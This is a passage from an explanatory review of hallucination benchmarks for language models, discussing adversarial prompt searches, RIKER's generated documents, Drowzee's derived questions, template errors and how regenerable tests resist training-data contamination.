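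They also tried 200 of the prompts written for Mistral 7B on four other models, including GPT-4o-mini. Each of the five models scored at least 80 on 107 to 114 of the prompts, so the set was about equally difficult for all of them. But all five models scored at least 80 on only 20 of the same prompts. If their failures had been unrelated, we would expect about 11 such prompts by chance.

The correlations between the models' scores on individual prompts were also low, from 0.04 to 0.19. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that different models have different weak points. Random variation may explain part of the low correlations, since the same model can answer a prompt well once and badly the next time. Running each prompt several times on each model would help separate the two explanations.

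### Failure rates and ordinary use

A model that fails on three-quarters of its stress tests doesn't hallucinate in three-quarters of its ordinary answers. The search keeps the prompts that led to the worst answers, so its failure rate partly measures how long it ran. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing on each version of a prompt, and that the attempts are independent. After k attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

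1 − 0.8ᵏ

With five attempts this is 67%, even if the rewrites have no effect. A useful control would be to run the original prompt five times and keep the worst answer.

The results on other models are good evidence that the rewritten prompts are difficult, because the search hadn't chosen the prompts based on those models' failures. Mistral 7B itself scored at least 80 on 54% of the 200 prompts, compared with 76% of its retained responses in the main experiment. If the model answered the 200 prompts afresh, we should expect some fall in the percentage, because each search had kept the worst of several answers.

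Lee and colleagues say that their method measures vulnerability under pressure, not prevalence (the share of ordinary answers that contain a hallucination). Estimating prevalence requires a sample of real user questions. A stress test is better suited to finding faults before users do. For that purpose, a single valid prompt that makes the clinic's chatbot reverse a doctor's opinion is useful even if no patient ever types it.

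RIKER doesn't select for failure, but its overall score isn't an estimate of prevalence either, because Roig chose the mix of questions. If type k makes up a share sₖ of the questions and the model's error rate on that type is eₖ, the overall error rate is

e = Σₖ sₖ eₖ

At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B had an overall error rate of 22.4% on RIKER's mix of questions. For a company whose questions were 90% about one document, 5% about several and 5% about missing information, the same results would give an overall error rate of about 13%. A company can put its own mix into the formula, but the result is reliable only if its documents are about as easy to read as RIKER's.

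### Artificial texts and faulty generators

RIKER's documents are all in English and are tidier than most real ones, with no scanning errors, inconsistent formatting or conflicting statements. Templates work well for names, dates and amounts that a program can check. They work less well for facts spread across a document, such as a doctor's opposition that becomes clear only over several paragraphs, or an "except on Sundays" that appears on another page.

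Roig says that passing the benchmark doesn't guarantee success on real documents, but that a model that fails it will also fail on them. The second claim is plausible but unproven. Hundreds of near-identical leases might confuse a model more than a varied set of real documents would.

Generators also make mistakes, and one bad template can spoil thousands of questions. For example, one of the clinic templates produces "The York clinic opened in March 2024 under Dr Patel", which doesn't say that Dr Patel still leads it. A careful model might therefore leave York out of the clinics that Dr Patel leads, and the program would mark it wrong.

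Rules for deriving facts can fail in similar ways. Drowzee reverses some questions by replacing a word with its opposite and reversing the expected answer. This works for many pairs of words, but it can give a wrong answer for "before" and "after". If two clinics opened on the same day, the first opened neither before nor after the second, so the correct answer to both questions is "no".

Even a sound rule gives a wrong answer if it starts from a false fact. *Drowzee* illustrates negation with the statement that Haruki Murakami won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature, although the paper correctly says elsewhere that he has never won it. This mistake is in an example, but an error in Wikidata could produce a wrong test answer in the same way. RIKER avoids this problem because its facts are true by definition within its invented world.

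Using a language model to write the texts would make them more natural, but the model might leave out or change a fact, which would make the answer key wrong. Roig also cites research in which smaller models were biased towards text they had generated. A tester can reduce these risks by having people read a random sample of the documents and answer the questions without seeing the key.

### What fresh tests gain

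Published benchmarks lose value when their questions get into training data, as happened to TruthfulQA. Roig cites research in which a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on those tests. The usual filters for removing test questions from training data didn't catch the reworded questions.

With RIKER, a tester can generate new leases with new names and rents, so memorising the old answers doesn't help a model. The tester can also publish the full test after each round, which is risky with a fixed set of questions. FACTS Grounding keeps half of its prompts private for that reason.

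Testers can also make a generated test harder when it becomes too easy. They can add documents or ask questions that combine more of them, and Drowzee can chain more rules together. GLM-4.5 answered 94.7% of RIKER's questions correctly at 32,000 tokens, which leaves little room to show improvement, but only 84.4% at 128,000 tokens. Making a test longer doesn't make every part of it harder, though, and GLM-4.5 did slightly better on the one-document questions at 128,000 tokens.

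Generating new documents doesn't protect against a developer who trains a model on documents from the same generator. If there are only a few templates, the model can learn where a lease states the rent without getting better at reading contracts in general. Roig acknowledges that a generator with too little variety offers almost no protection. Testers can hold back some templates or document types, then check whether a model that does well on familiar leases does equally well on documents of an unfamiliar kind.
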